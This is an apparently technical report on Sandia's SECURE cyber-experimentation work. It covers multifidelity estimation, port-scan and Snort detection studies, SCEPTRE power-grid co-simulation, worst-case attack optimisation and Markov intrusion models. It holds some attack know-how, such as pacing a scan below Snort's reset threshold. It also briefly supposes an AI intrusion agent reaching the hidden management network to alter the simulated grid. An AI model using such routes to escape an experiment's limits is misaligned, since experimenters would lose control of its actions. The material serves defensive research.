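The ranking of the inputs also depends on the ranges over which they vary. For the 40 emulated settings, the team changed the ranges and reduced the inputs to five: total benign traffic, total malicious traffic, the fraction of each with the signature, and Snort's memory. Malicious traffic varied only between 10 and 20 packets a second, with the signature in 1 to 2.5 per cent of packets, while benign traffic went up to 3,000 packets a second. Under these ranges, if Snort inspects every packet, false alerts account for about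 nine-tenths of the variation in total alerts. In the screening, the infection accounted for nearly all of it. Forty settings for five inputs is also slightly below the project's own recommendation of ten per input.

### Combining 40 emulated settings with a cheap model

The estimate from 40 settings could be too high or too low because of which settings the random sampling picked. The mathematical model can help correct this because it runs fast enough for the team to compare its average over those 40 settings with its average over tens of thousands. This method is called multifidelity estimation because it combines a faithful model with a less faithful one. Pinar, Tarman and colleagues (2021) write in SECURE's handbook, *Science & Engineering of Cyber Security by Uncertainty Quantification and Rigorous Experimentation*, that they know of no earlier use of it on network emulations.

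The estimate is

Q̂ = H(N) − α[L(N) − L(rN)]

H(N) is the emulation's average over N settings, L(N) is the cheap model's average over the same settings, and L(rN) is the cheap model's average over r times as many. The weight α controls the size of the correction. (The final report writes the correction with a plus sign, which only reverses the sign of α.)

In an invented example, the emulation averages 4.6 alerts over its 40 settings, while the low-fidelity model averages 4.5 over the same settings and 4.0 over the larger sample. The 40 settings therefore evidently produce about 0.5 more alerts than is typical. With α at 1, the corrected estimate is 4.6 − 0.5 = 4.1. The best α is ρσ_H/σ_L, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results, and σ_H and σ_L are the standard deviations of the emulation's and the low-fidelity model's results. The best α was close to 1 at later times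 in the study.

The correction reduces the variance of the estimate to a fraction

1 − ρ²(r − 1)/r

of what it was. Even with unlimited cheap runs, this cannot fall below 1 − ρ². The most efficient r is √[(C_H/C_L) × ρ²/(1 − ρ²)], where C_H and C_L are the costs of one setting on each model. A setting took 27 minutes to emulate and about 0.01 seconds to calculate, a ratio of 162,000. The team arrived at an r of 2,171, or 86,840 settings for the cheap model. These took about 14 minutes to calculate, roughly half the time needed to emulate one more setting.

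A fast model can be noisy too, as a network simulator with random traffic would be. The team studied this case by having the mathematical model return one random count per run, instead of the exact average, with each run taking 0.001 seconds. With more replicates, the model's averages become less noisy and match the emulation's more closely, but each setting takes longer to run. The best number of replicates was between 100 and 300, depending on the time at which the team counted alerts. They chose 274, the optimum for alerts in the first second.

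Geraci and colleagues compared this choice with ten replicates at the same total cost, about 4.6 million runs of the cheap model:

| Estimate | Settings for the cheap model | Replicates per setting | Variance left at 1 second | At 5 seconds | At 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 emulated settings only | None | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With ten cheap replicates | 461,472 | 10 | 42.4% | 9.0% | 4.9% |
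| With 274 cheap replicates | 16,840 | 274 | 29.7% | 5.6% | 3.4% |

With 274 replicates, the variance fell by about 70 per cent at one second and 97 per cent at ten. The 4.6 million runs would take about 77 minutes, on top of 18 hours of emulation. Matching the ten-second result with emulation alone would have taken 22 days, because the team would have needed about 1,180 settings (40/0.034) at ten replicates each.

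The team could have achieved part of this gain without a low-fidelity model. Given the rough values of V and σ² above, using a different setting for each of the 400 emulation runs would have left about 15 per cent of the variance at ten seconds. The multifidelity estimate is still clearly better, leaving 3.4 per cent. These percentages are approximate, though, because the team estimated the correlations from the same 40 settings.

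The 274 replicates were also unnecessary for this model, because it can calculate exact averages. An r of 2,171 corresponds to a ρ² of about 0.967, which gives the same cut of about 97 per cent with a fifth of the extra computing time. The result will be more useful to people whose faster model is a random simulator.

### When a cheap model can replace emulation

In the sensitivity analysis, the mathematical model completely replaced the emulation, so any error in the model directly affected the results. This was a reasonable risk for separating important inputs from unimportant ones, since a modest error would not reverse a ranking of 87 per cent against 5 per cent. The risk would be greater for estimating a detection probability, where a 15 per cent error in the average number of alerts could change the result from 0.565 to 0.372.

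Multifidelity estimation is safer because the emulation still determines the answer. A fast model that always predicts twice as many alerts as the emulation could not replace it, but would be ideal for the correction because the two are perfectly correlated, and α would be 0.5. Swiler and colleagues found that a cruder model can be the better choice. They emulated 100 web requests between a client and a server, and simulated the same exchange in ns-3. A simulation with ten requests had a correlation of 0.86 with the emulation and took 1.6 per cent of the computation. One with a single request and a shorter delay had a correlation of 0.90 and took 0.2 per cent. For the same amount of computation, the method cut the variance about fourfold.

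In *Exploration of multifidelity UQ sampling strategies for computer network applications*, Geraci, Crussell and colleagues (2021) tried the method on several network problems of increasing difficulty and found it more efficient than emulation alone on all of them. In *Rigorous Cyber Experimentation for Science of Security*, Pinar (2021) reports another example, in which the method cut the variance by more than 70 per cent with extra computation equivalent to 11 runs of the more computationally demanding model.

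The gain depends mainly on the correlation and less on speed. Variance can fall by at most 81 per cent at a correlation of 0.9, and by only 25 per cent at 0.5. *Experimental Validation of a Command and Control Traffic Detection Model* reports that the mathematical model is 70 to 3,000 times faster, far below 162,000, probably because the comparison covers a different calculation. Even if the model were only 70 times faster, the correlation at ten seconds would cut the computing time needed to reach a given precision by about 90 per cent.

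These figures leave out the work of building the mathematical model. Pinar warned that such models take expertise, time and money to develop. Snort suited the method because it inspects packets one at a time by fixed rules, which a short formula can describe. The formula would not have predicted faults such as the 13-second stalls that Crussell's team found with the e1000 network card. An experimenter looking for such faults has to run the real software. Multifidelity estimation also cannot correct errors in the emulation itself, such as unrealistic traffic, because it only makes the estimate of the emulation's average more precise.

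An AI intrusion agent would be much harder to model than Snort because it chooses each step in response to the last reply. Researchers could still use a simplified network simulation as the low-fidelity model, and run the agent on both the simulated and emulated networks at the same settings to measure how closely the results correlate. But the agent takes time and money to run, and simulating the network would not reduce either. The cost ratio would probably be far below even 70, so the saving would be smaller.

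## Overload and reproduction in SECURE's port-scanning study

SECURE's researchers imagined an attack that starts with malware on the electricity company's office network. The attacker then moves to an engineering workstation in the control centre and searches for remote terminal units (RTUs), the field devices that link the company's control system to equipment in its substations. The researchers emulated this search, then tested the emulation by deliberately overloading it, helping a university team repeat it on different software, and comparing it with physical equipment.

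### Twenty-four devices and one detector

The 27 virtual machines in the emulated network are 24 RTUs in eight substations, a router, the attacker's workstation and a machine running Snort. Snort monitors all the traffic between the control centre and the substations. The attacker uses Nmap, an open-source scanner, to find RTUs with a particular port open. In the scenario, an RTU with that port open is vulnerable to CRASHOVERRIDE, the malware that attackers are thought to have used against Ukraine's power grid in 2016.

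Nmap tries to open a connection to each RTU. The four vulnerable RTUs accept. Eight have the port closed and refuse with a reset packet, which reveals that the device exists but is not running the vulnerable program. The other 12 are behind a filter and send nothing back. Snort detects the scan from these resets, raising an alert when it sees five or more within 60 seconds.

An attacker can try to avoid this by scanning more slowly. The fast scan probed six RTUs at a time with a 5-second delay, and the slow scan probed four at a time with a 10-second delay. In every run, the team recorded how many ports of each type Nmap had found by each second and when Snort raised its first alert. Some runs used a fixed scanning order with no packet loss, and others used a random order with 10 per cent packet loss.

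Pinar and colleagues report a detection probability of 0.69 within 30 seconds for the fast scan and 0.70 within 61 seconds for the slow one, so slowing down gained the attacker only about half a minute. An attacker could do much better against this rule by sending one probe every 16 seconds, which would never cause more than four resets in a minute and would cover all 24 devices in just over six minutes, not counting retries. The two probabilities apply to these Nmap settings, not to Snort's detection of scans in general.

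As in the command-and-control study, the team also wrote a mathematical model. It lists every group of RTUs that Nmap might pick next and calculates the chance of each, as well as the chance that a probe times out and needs repeating. For example, there are 10,626 ways to choose the slow scan's first four RTUs from 24, and 4,845 of them include no vulnerable device, so the first group has a 46 per cent chance of containing nothing useful to the attacker. The model follows each possibility to the end of the scan and counts the resets. Vugrin and colleagues compared the model with 1,000 emulated runs, and its average number of open ports stayed within the emulation's 95 per cent confidence interval.

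### How many copies fit on one node

In *Verification of Cyber Emulation Experiments Through Virtual Machine and Host Metrics*, Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues (2022) tested how many copies of the experiment one node could run before overload changed the results. They ran 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 20, 33 and 50 isolated copies on a single node with 64 logical processor cores. They planned about 400 runs at each level, so a single copy ran 400 times and 50 copies ran 8 times each. They fixed the scanning order and dropped no packets so that the load on the node was the main thing that could change the results. Of nearly 3,200 planned runs, 3,038 produced enough data to analyse.

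The team treated the results from a single copy as the correct baseline and compared the other results with it using Tukey's test, which compares the averages of several groups while allowing for the number of comparisons. With up to ten copies, or 270 virtual machines, the average alert time did not differ significantly from the baseline. With 20, 33 and 50 copies, the alerts came significantly later on average, and their times spread out into a long tail. At 50 copies, the node was running 1,350 virtual machines, about 21 per core.

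An experimenter would also like to recognise a spoiled run without repeating the whole overload test. Thorpe and colleagues recorded telemetry (measurements of the load on the node and its virtual machines) and looked for thresholds that would separate good runs from bad. They counted a run as good if its alert time fell within the middle 95 per cent of alert times from single-copy runs.

| Measurement | Reject the run if | Result |
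|---|---|---|
| System load: processes running or waiting for a processor on the node | It exceeds 64, the number of logical cores | Remaining runs matched the baseline well, but more bad runs got through |
| Throughput: average network traffic in the experiment | It falls below 250 kilobytes per second | Remaining runs matched the baseline well, but more good runs were lost |
| Stolen cycles: time a virtual machine spends waiting for a processor | There are any | Remaining runs matched the baseline less well |

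All three limits rejected many good runs, especially when many copies were running. The throughput limit was bound to reject good runs because the team set it at the average for single-copy runs. Roughly half of those runs must have fallen below it, unless they were very unevenly distributed. The node reports system load as a one-minute average, but a run may take less than a minute, so the figure can partly reflect what happened before the run began.

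The limits also did not work for the command-and-control experiment. It has only four virtual machines, and the team could not overload the node with it until they halved the node's processing power. The results then began to change at around 20 copies. This probably explains why Sandia's earlier documents disagreed about whether 25 copies were safe. With 32 cores available, a load limit of 32 let too many bad runs through, and a limit of 14 worked better. An experimenter with a new network would therefore have to find new limits, starting from a baseline free of overload.

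Rejecting runs based on their telemetry could also bias trials of AI intrusion agents. An agent that runs many tools at once raises the load itself, so the filter might remove its most aggressive attempts and change its measured success rate. It would be safer to find out beforehand how many copies can run without overload and stay below that number.

Another option is to slow the virtual machines' clocks, a technique known as time dilation. If one virtual second passes for every two real ones, each machine gets twice as much processor time per virtual second, so an overloaded node may keep up. The experimenter must also halve the real speed of the network links and double their delays, or the network will seem twice as fast from inside. But each run then takes twice as long, so 20 copies at half speed produce no more results per hour than ten at full speed. The technique is more useful for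 a single network that is too big for its hardware. It also doesn't slow anything outside the emulation, so an AI agent running on an outside computer would appear to run twice as fast.

### Repeating the study at Texas A&M

Sandia's researchers next worked with a team at Texas A&M University to test whether others could reproduce the results on a different testbed. The university used CORE, an emulator that runs each network device as a Linux container. All the containers ran inside one virtual machine with 16 processors and 32 gigabytes of memory, whereas Sandia's minimega gave every device its own virtual machine.

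Sandia shared its network description, SCORCH files and Snort settings, and both teams used the same software versions. Tarman and colleagues report that this was still not enough to reproduce the study. The original paper did not state which addresses had open, closed or filtered ports, or give the exact commands for dropping packets. It also gave no order for a fixed scan, because the original study had always scanned in random order.

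After the teams had settled these details, their results still differed noticeably. They exchanged recordings of their traffic and alerts, and discovered that only one team was restarting Snort between runs. Without a restart, Snort could count resets from the end of one run towards an alert in the next. The results became much closer once both teams restarted it. Trials of AI agents would have the same fault if experimenters restored the attacked machines between attempts but left the detector with data from the previous attempt.

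The teams ran each scenario 100 times on each testbed and compared the number of ports found at every second. They tried four statistical measures. The t-test compares two averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which the command-and-control study also used, compares whole distributions. For each number x, let F₁(x) be the fraction of Sandia's runs that had found x ports or fewer, and F₂(x) the same fraction for Texas A&M. The test uses the largest gap between them:

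D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

The area metric adds up all the gaps instead:

A = Σ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

In an invented example, the scan has found no open port after 20 seconds in 25 per cent of Sandia's runs, one in 60 per cent and two in 15 per cent. The figures for Texas A&M are 20, 57 and 23 per cent. The cumulative distributions differ by 0.05 at zero ports (0.25 − 0.20) and 0.08 at one port (0.85 − 0.77), so D is 0.08 and the area metric, A, is 0.13 of a port. The area metric is in the same units as the data, but it has no standard threshold for deciding whether two results agree.

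A difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test if the statistic D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), where n is the number of runs on each testbed. The difference in the example would not be significant with 100 runs, where the threshold is 0.19, but it would be with 1,000 runs, where the threshold falls to 0.06.

The fourth measure, the relative Hausdorff distance, comes from the study of graphs. It measures how far one curve must shift horizontally and vertically, in proportion, to match the other. It tended to jump between a few values because the number of ports found has only a few possible values. Tarman and colleagues also found the t-test unsuitable for these counts, and recommend using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the area metric together.

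With a fixed order and no lost packets, the scan found the same number of ports on both testbeds at every second. With random order and losses, the average counts differed by up to 0.2 ports at some times, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test showed no significant difference. These results are good evidence that the testbeds behaved similarly, but 100 runs are too few to rule out modest differences.

Snort's alert times show that a single statistical test can be misleading. In the fast scan without randomness, the two testbeds' alerts differed by only milliseconds, which doesn't matter for most purposes. But each testbed's alerts were so tightly clustered that the test gave a p-value of 0, meaning that the distributions were clearly different. In the slow random scan, the alert times differed by tens of seconds, which might matter, but they were so spread out that the p-value was 0.155, which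 is not significant.

### Comparing the emulation with physical equipment

Two emulators can agree without either being realistic, so the Sandia team repeated the scan on physical nodes of its Carnac cluster, with a separate computer for each role. Pinar and colleagues report that both port discovery and detection times matched the emulation very well, though they give no figures. They attribute the match partly to the computers running exactly the same operating systems as the virtual machines. Like the earlier web-server comparison, this test mainly measured the effect of virtualisation and could not show whether an ordinary Linux computer is a good substitute for an RTU.

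Huang, Wlazlo and colleagues addressed that question at Texas A&M in *Validating an emulation-based cybersecurity model with a physical testbed* (2023). Real field devices have limited processing power, which could slow their replies and change the timing of a scan. The team used a real automation controller and three real protective relays (devices that disconnect faulty parts of a grid) as the four vulnerable RTUs. CORE emulated the eight closed devices, and rules in a physical network switch made the other 12 silent. Nmap and Snort ran on separate laptops.

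Getting this network to behave like the emulation took a lot of expert work. At first, the switch copied each packet to Snort twice, on the way in and on the way out, which doubled the alerts. The switch's rules also kept the laptops from communicating with each other, so the team had to synchronise their clocks beforehand and run them on a timetable. Each fast run had a three-minute slot and each slow run a five-minute slot. A thousand slow runs would take about 83 hours, because one set of relays could handle only one run at a time.

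The relays also did not respond to the attacker's laptop, because they accept connections only from approved machines, so the team added the laptop to the approved list. A real attacker would first have had to impersonate the controller in the control centre, so the physical test skipped an important defence.

Packet losses also differed. Every machine dropped packets in the emulation, but only the attacker's laptop did in the physical testbed, because the team could not make the relays drop them. If two emulated machines each drop 10 per cent of incoming packets, 19 per cent of exchanges lose either the probe or its reply (1 − 0.9²). In the physical testbed the figure would be 10 per cent. Retries would reduce the effect of this difference on the number of ports found. The effect on detection could be larger, because a probe that never reaches an RTU causes no reset for Snort to count.

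Each site ran every scenario 1,000 times. Without randomness, the number of ports found was identical at every second. With randomness, the averages differed slightly, but the p-values always stayed above 0.05. They were lowest for closed ports in the slow scan, between about 80 and 130 seconds. To check how stable the p-values were, the team also drew 500 new samples from the recorded runs, a method called bootstrapping. Some samples gave values below 0.05, and a few for the fast scan were near zero. Resampling adds random variation of its own, so some low values would be expected even if the testbeds were identical.

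Huang and colleagues concluded that the physical results validated the emulation, which is reasonable for port discovery. However, the usual form of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is less likely to detect a difference when the data take few values, and here the number of open ports found could only range from 0 to 4. The two sites were also certain to agree towards the end of a scan, when nearly every run had found all four.

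A stronger test would set a tolerance in advance, such as the averages never differing by more than a quarter of a port. With 1,000 runs at each site, the uncertainty in that difference would be only about 0.1 of a port, so the existing data would probably be enough. Other researchers could try this, because Vugrin and Huang published data from Sandia's emulation, CORE and the physical testbed in *Dataset of Port Scanning Attacks on Emulation Testbed and Hardware-in-the-loop Testbed*.

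The detection results are less certain. Pinar and colleagues report that the Sandia and Texas A&M teams ran out of time to compare detection times on the field devices. The probabilities of 0.69 and 0.70 are therefore based on the emulation, the mathematical model and the physical nodes at Sandia, all of which used ordinary computers in place of RTUs.

### What a working utility would add

The physical testbed was designed to match the emulation, so comparing the two could not show the effects of real utility conditions that both lacked. Only four of the 24 RTUs were real, and all four came from one manufacturer. A single switch connected the control centre to devices that a utility would spread over eight distant sites, where slow or unreliable links could delay replies. The only background traffic was routine communication between the controllers and relays. At a utility, faulty equipment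 and maintenance might also cause resets, which would add false alerts and make a genuine scan harder to notice.

The comparison was not fully independent either. When the two sites disagreed, the teams looked for the cause and corrected it, because they needed to run the same experiment. This removes mistakes that affect one site but leaves any that both share. A comparison with a utility's own records would be harder to pass, because the teams could not change the utility's network to match their emulation. In 2020, Vugrin and colleagues listed a comparison with a "real" network as future work.

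### From one attack step to a whole attack

Pinar and colleagues recommend a hierarchy of validation. Researchers first validate individual components or steps of an attack, such as a malicious email or a scan, then several steps together, and finally the full attack. Testing steps together matters because one step can change the conditions for the next. For example, a noisy scan might lead the operators to disconnect a machine that the attacker needs later.

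SECURE's work stayed at the lowest level of this hierarchy. The team compared one step, the scan, with field devices, but only for port discovery. They checked the command-and-control step against a mathematical model. The final report does not describe a physical comparison for any group of steps or for the whole attack.

The team combined the steps in a nine-stage model of the whole attack, with a probability of moving from each stage to the next. The probabilities for the command-and-control and scanning stages came from the emulations and mathematical models, and others came from public evaluations of security products or from expert judgement. An attacker has a 43.5 per cent chance of avoiding detection at the command-and-control stage when Snort can keep up with the traffic, and a 31 per cent chance during a fast scan, which gives a 13 per cent chance of getting through both.

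That figure assumes success at one stage does not affect the chance of success at the other. But an attacker skilled enough to hide command traffic would probably also scan more carefully, so that attacker's true chance could be much higher. Researchers would have to run both stages as one continuous attack, in the emulation and on physical equipment, to check the combined figure. Trials of AI intrusion agents would need this kind of validation from the start, because an agent chooses its own steps and researchers cannot validate each one in advance.

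## SCEPTRE's control systems joined to a simulated power grid

The attack in SECURE's scenario ends when malware on the electricity company's RTUs switches off customers' power. Emulating the computers alone can show that the malware reached the RTUs, but not how much power the customers lost. To measure the loss, Sandia's researchers used SCEPTRE, which connects an emulated control system to a simulation of the equipment it controls. *SCEPTRE* (Sahakian, Abate and colleagues, 2025) lists power grids, refineries, water treatment, pipelines and railways among the systems the platform has modelled.

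### From the operator's screen to the power lines

The control centre's computers are virtual machines running the same commercial software a utility would install. A program called a solver, such as PowerWorld, simulates the power grid by calculating voltages and power flows from a description of the generators, lines and loads. The field devices sit between the two and are mainly RTUs and programmable logic controllers (PLCs, small industrial computers that run control logic). Most of these devices are generic programs that Sandia wrote, not copies of one manufacturer's product.

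The field devices communicate with the control centre using the same protocols as real ones. These include Modbus, a simple protocol for reading and writing numbered values; DNP3, which is common between control centres and substations; and IEC 61850, a standard for equipment inside substations. The devices exchange values with the solver through another program, the provider, over a separate management network. This network replaces the wires that connect a real RTU to its sensors and breakers.

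Suppose that a power station supplies a town with 150 megawatts (MW) over two identical lines, A and B, and an operator opens the breaker on line A. Sandia National Laboratories' *The SCEPTRE User App* describes the programs that the command passes through:

1. The operator clicks on the breaker in the human-machine interface (HMI), a web page supplied by the SCADA server.
2. The SCADA server passes the request to an OPC server, which translates between the control software and the protocols of the field devices.
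3. The OPC server sends the RTU a DNP3 command to open the breaker. The command crosses the emulated network, where a firewall could block it or an intrusion detector could record it.
4. The RTU sends the breaker's new position to the provider over the management network.
5. The provider passes the change to the solver, which recalculates the power flows.
6. The provider publishes the new values to the field devices. The OPC server collects them, and the HMI shows line A out of service.

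For step 5, many grid studies use an approximation called DC power flow. (The grid still uses alternating current, but the equations resemble those for direct current.) The power on a line is

f = b(θ₁ − θ₂)

where b measures how easily the line carries power, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the phase angles of the voltage at its two ends. With both lines in service, each carries 75 MW. When line A opens, the difference between the angles has to double, and line B carries all 150 MW. If line B can safely carry only 100 MW, a protective relay on a real grid would probably disconnect it, and the town would lose power. In SCEPTRE, this happens only if the model includes the relay.

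The management network is meant to be invisible to anyone inside the experiment. But an AI intrusion agent that took full control of an emulated RTU might find the connection to this network, which a real RTU does not have, and use it to change the simulated grid directly. Experimenters would need to block this route or disqualify runs in which the agent used it.

### Adding real equipment

Experimenters can replace any of the generic devices with a real one, which is called hardware in the loop. Sandia National Laboratories' *Hardware-in-the-Loop* explains that a router needs only a connection to the right VLAN, but a relay or PLC also measures voltages and currents, which a network cable cannot supply. A SCEPTRE program called Siren therefore controls a small device that turns the solver's values into electrical signals and reads the signals the equipment sends back.

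Sahakian and colleagues demonstrate this with the fictional Day Valley Power Authority. Its grid is part of a standard test model with 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Four generic RTUs and one real Siemens PLC control it. The PLC's default settings let it accept commands from any machine on its network, so an attacker could bypass the HMI and its limits on generator output. In the demonstration, the attacker opened a breaker, changed a generator's output and closed the breaker. With the generator at 50 MW, the grid kept running, but at 100 MW, which the HMI would not have allowed, the grid blacked out.

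The team simulated the blackout but needed the real PLC because the suspected weakness was in that product's configuration, which a generic device would not reproduce.

### Malware on a synthetic Texas grid

SECURE's researchers used SCEPTRE to study malware modelled on CRASHOVERRIDE, which sends field devices ordinary switching commands. They used a synthetic grid from Texas A&M University, with 2,000 buses spread over a map of Texas. The full model also has a communication network with two balancing authorities (organisations that match supply and demand across a region), 150 utility control centres and 1,251 substations. The team emulated a small part of this network, with 49 field devices and either nine or 11 substations (Pinar and colleagues give both figures).

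The team ran 800 experiments. Dakota selected which RTUs the malware would target, how long it would wait between actions and whether it would act once or repeatedly. SCORCH then loaded those settings, ran the experiment and reset it. Each run had 30 seconds of normal operation followed by two minutes of attack, so running all 800 one after another would take at least 33 hours.

Lost load generally rose with the number of RTUs hit, but it varied widely among attacks of the same size. An attack on four RTUs could do a lot of damage or very little, depending on which four they were. The average was therefore a poor guide to any particular attack, so the team also fitted a line that about 95 per cent of runs should fall below:

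lost load = 440.18 + 27.10 × (number of RTUs hit)

In the study's normalised units, the line gives a near-worst loss of about 549 when the malware hits four RTUs and about 657 when it hits eight, so doubling the size of the attack raises the loss by only 20 per cent. The line cannot be right for the smallest attacks, since it predicts a loss of 440 when the malware hits no RTUs.

The team turned off all the protective relays so that the malware's effects would be easier to see. This could bias the results in either direction. In the two-line example, a simulation without relays would leave line B carrying 150 MW and show no lost load, while on a real grid the town might lose power. In other cases, relays would keep the damage from spreading. The 800 runs are therefore useful for comparing attacks on this model, but not for estimating what such malware would do to Texas.

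### Searching for the worst attack

There are 211,876 ways to choose four RTUs from 49, so 800 runs spread over attacks of many sizes will almost certainly miss the worst ones. SECURE's optimisation team looked for those directly with a method called N-k analysis. The grid has N components, the attacker disables up to k of them, and the operator then adjusts the remaining generators to keep as many customers supplied as possible. The worst case is

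W(k) = max over A of [min over r of L(A, r)]

where A is a set of up to k components, r is one of the operator's possible responses, and L is the lost load. The attacker picks A to make the loss as large as possible, knowing that the operator will pick the r that makes it as small as possible.

A small example shows why random attacks give too low an estimate. A grid has 20 lines, two of which supply a city that needs 100 MW. Either line can carry the full 100 MW alone. Of the 190 possible pairs of lines, only this pair causes a loss when attacked, and the loss is 100 MW. The average loss from a random pair is about half a megawatt, and a sample of 100 random pairs has a 59 per cent chance of missing the damaging one.

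Pinar and colleagues found the same effect on a standard test grid with 118 buses. For each attack size, they compared 1,000 random attacks with the worst one from the N-k search, which could do much more damage than any of the random ones. A sample of 1,000 is large enough to estimate the 95th percentile of damage but not the maximum, since there are about 175 million ways to choose five buses from 118. The maximum matters because a capable attacker would not choose targets at random.

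The search becomes slow for large attacks, even on grids with a few hundred buses. *A Scalable Lower Bound for the Worst-Case Relay Attack Problem* (Johnson and Dey, 2021) made it faster by leaving out the equation for f above, which forces power to divide between parallel lines in fixed proportions. Without it, the imaginary operator can send power along any line with spare capacity, so the calculated loss is never more than the loss with the equation included. This gives a lower bound on the worst case that is often close to the full answer. Large attacks matter because someone attacking through a computer network can hit distant substations at once, without having to travel to them as a physical attacker would.

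In the model used to calculate the worst case, the attacker knows the whole grid, which exaggerates the danger from most real intruders. But the operator also sees all the damage and responds perfectly, which would be difficult with malware controlling the RTUs, so a real attack could do more harm than the calculated maximum. One way to check is to run the worst attacks in an emulation. *Cyber-Physical Emulation and Optimization of Worst-Case Cyber Attacks on the Power Grid* (Castillo, Arguello and colleagues, 2019) had already combined optimization and emulation to study the CRASHOVERRIDE malware.

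### Dividing the control network

The same kind of search can help a utility decide how to divide its control network into separately protected parts. *A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (Arguello, Johnson and Gearhart, 2021) adds a third player, a designer who moves first. The attacker has to break into a balancing authority's network, then a control centre's, then a substation's, and can break into only a fixed number of networks.

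In one example from Arguello and colleagues, an attacker needs to enter three networks to control both relays at a substation. After the designer splits the networks at the control centre and the substation, with one relay on each side, the attacker needs to enter five. On a nine-bus test grid, an attacker able to enter five networks could cut off the full load of 315 MW before the networks were split and 215 MW afterwards. They report that the best split reduced the worst-case loss by 31 per cent on that grid and by 56 per cent on a 30-bus grid.

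These savings depend on every network being equally hard to enter. If the same stolen password opens both halves of a substation, splitting the substation adds almost no work for the attacker.

The SECURE team then tried the method on the Texas model. They calculated the worst attack on the original network and on the best division of it, and emulated each attack with 100 combinations of the malware's other settings. Lost load was clearly lower with the new division, though Pinar and colleagues do not say by how much. To represent the new division, the team only changed the list of RTUs that the malware attacked to match the optimiser's answer, and did not build the new firewalls and subnetworks. The emulation therefore showed that attacking the new set of RTUs does less damage, but did not test whether the divided network would keep an intruder away from the original set. An AI intrusion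 agent could test this, since it would have to find its own way through the firewalls.

### The whole intrusion as a chain of probabilities

SECURE's nine-stage model of the whole attack is a Markov model, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. Outkin, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data*, describe its stages, which begin with "start" and end with "ready", when the attacker controls at least one RTU but has not yet used it. In each hour the attacker moves forward, stays in place, or fails and goes back to the start. These are the chances for the seven stages between:

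| Stage | Moves forward | Goes back to start | Stays | Moves forward eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a malicious email | 95% | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| Get a user to open the link | 22% | 65% | 13% | 25% |
| Run the malicious code | 75% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Find the engineering workstation | 47% | 25% | 28% | 65% |
| Contact the C2 server | 95% | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| Move to the workstation | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
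| Scan for RTUs | 32% | 50% | 18% | 39% |

The last column allows for waiting. For example, an attacker who is scanning eventually moves forward with probability 0.32/(0.32 + 0.50), or 39 per cent. Multiplying the values in that column gives the chance that a single attempt reaches the ready state:

0.95 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.39 ≈ 0.039

This matches Outkin and colleagues' estimate of about 4 per cent. They describe it as the chance of success in nine steps, but an attacker who never had to wait would succeed only 2 per cent of the time.

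All the numbers in the table come from published research or expert judgement. Replacing the values for the C2 stage and a fast scan with the 43.5 and 31 per cent measured in the emulations lowers the chance of success from 3.9 to 1.4 per cent. Most of the drop comes from the C2 stage, where the experts estimated a 5 per cent chance of detection and the emulation gave 56.5 per cent. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the emulated Snort had rules written for that particular malware. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason to measure the other stages too.

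For some stages, the team took detection rates from tests by MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. MITRE had tested security products from 12 companies by imitating a known hacking group, APT3. If nine of the 12 products detected a step, Outkin and colleagues gave it a detection probability of 0.75. This is the share of products that detected the step rather than the reliability of any one product, so a utility that bought one of the other three might miss the step every time.

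### An attacker who never learns

A 3.9 per cent chance of success per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 98 per cent, or 76 per cent with the measured values. At the rates in the table, reaching the ready state takes about 100 hours on average, including failed attempts.

The team therefore also calculated how much of the time an attacker would be in the ready state. If the defender has a 0.5 per cent chance per hour of catching the attacker there, the attacker stays for 200 hours on average and is ready 67 per cent of the time. Doubling that chance to 1 per cent cuts the figure to 50 per cent. Doubling the chance of catching the C2 message, from 5 to 10 per cent, cuts it only to 65 per cent. (Outkin and colleagues' table gives 5 per cent per hour for the ready state, but their finding that the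 attacker spends most of the time there fits the lower figure, which Pinar and colleagues use.)

Pinar and colleagues conclude that looking for malware already inside the control network would be most cost-effective. The model supports this only for an attacker who gets ready and then waits. An attacker who switched off the power on arrival would spend almost no time in the ready state, so the defender would have to catch them earlier. Outkin and colleagues add that a defender who relies on the last state has no further chance if detection fails there.

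The modelled attacker also doesn't learn from being caught, and starts again with the same method and the same chances. Outkin and colleagues call this attacker "eager", meaning that it starts each step as soon as the previous one is complete. Real attackers would change whatever had given them away. If an attacker learned to write emails that worked 50 per cent of the time instead of 25, each attempt would be twice as likely to succeed. Defenders learn too, and staff who had seen several such emails might report the next one.

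A Markov model can include learning if its states record what each side knows, but the number of states then grows quickly. A model of an AI intrusion agent that kept notes on earlier attempts would need such states.

SECURE's sensor-placement model includes an attacker who adapts. On the nine-bus grid, with made-up detection rates, an attacker trying to cut about 40 per cent of the load had a 72 per cent chance of avoiding detection. After the defender added seven sensors, the attacker, knowing where they were, chose the best remaining route, and the chance fell to 24 per cent. The same sensors would have looked at least as effective against an attacker who didn't know about them, so this is the more cautious estimate of their value.

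### What limits the fidelity

SCEPTRE can simulate a power grid only as accurately as its solver allows. A basic power-flow solver calculates where the grid will settle after a change, but a blackout can develop in the seconds before it settles. Stamp, Hart and Richardson, in *Integration of Dynamic Simulation for Infrastructure and Full Hardware Testing Capability*, proposed adding solvers that calculate the grid's behavior during those seconds, and SCEPTRE now supports several. The solver also has to run fast enough to match the emulated devices, which run in real time.

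In *Design and Evaluation of A Cyber-Physical Resilient Power System Testbed*, Sahu, Wlazlo and colleagues (2020) describe special-purpose computers such as RTDS and OPAL-RT as expensive but essential for simulating the fastest electrical effects. They chose PowerWorld's dynamic version for their testbed at Texas A&M because it can handle large grids.

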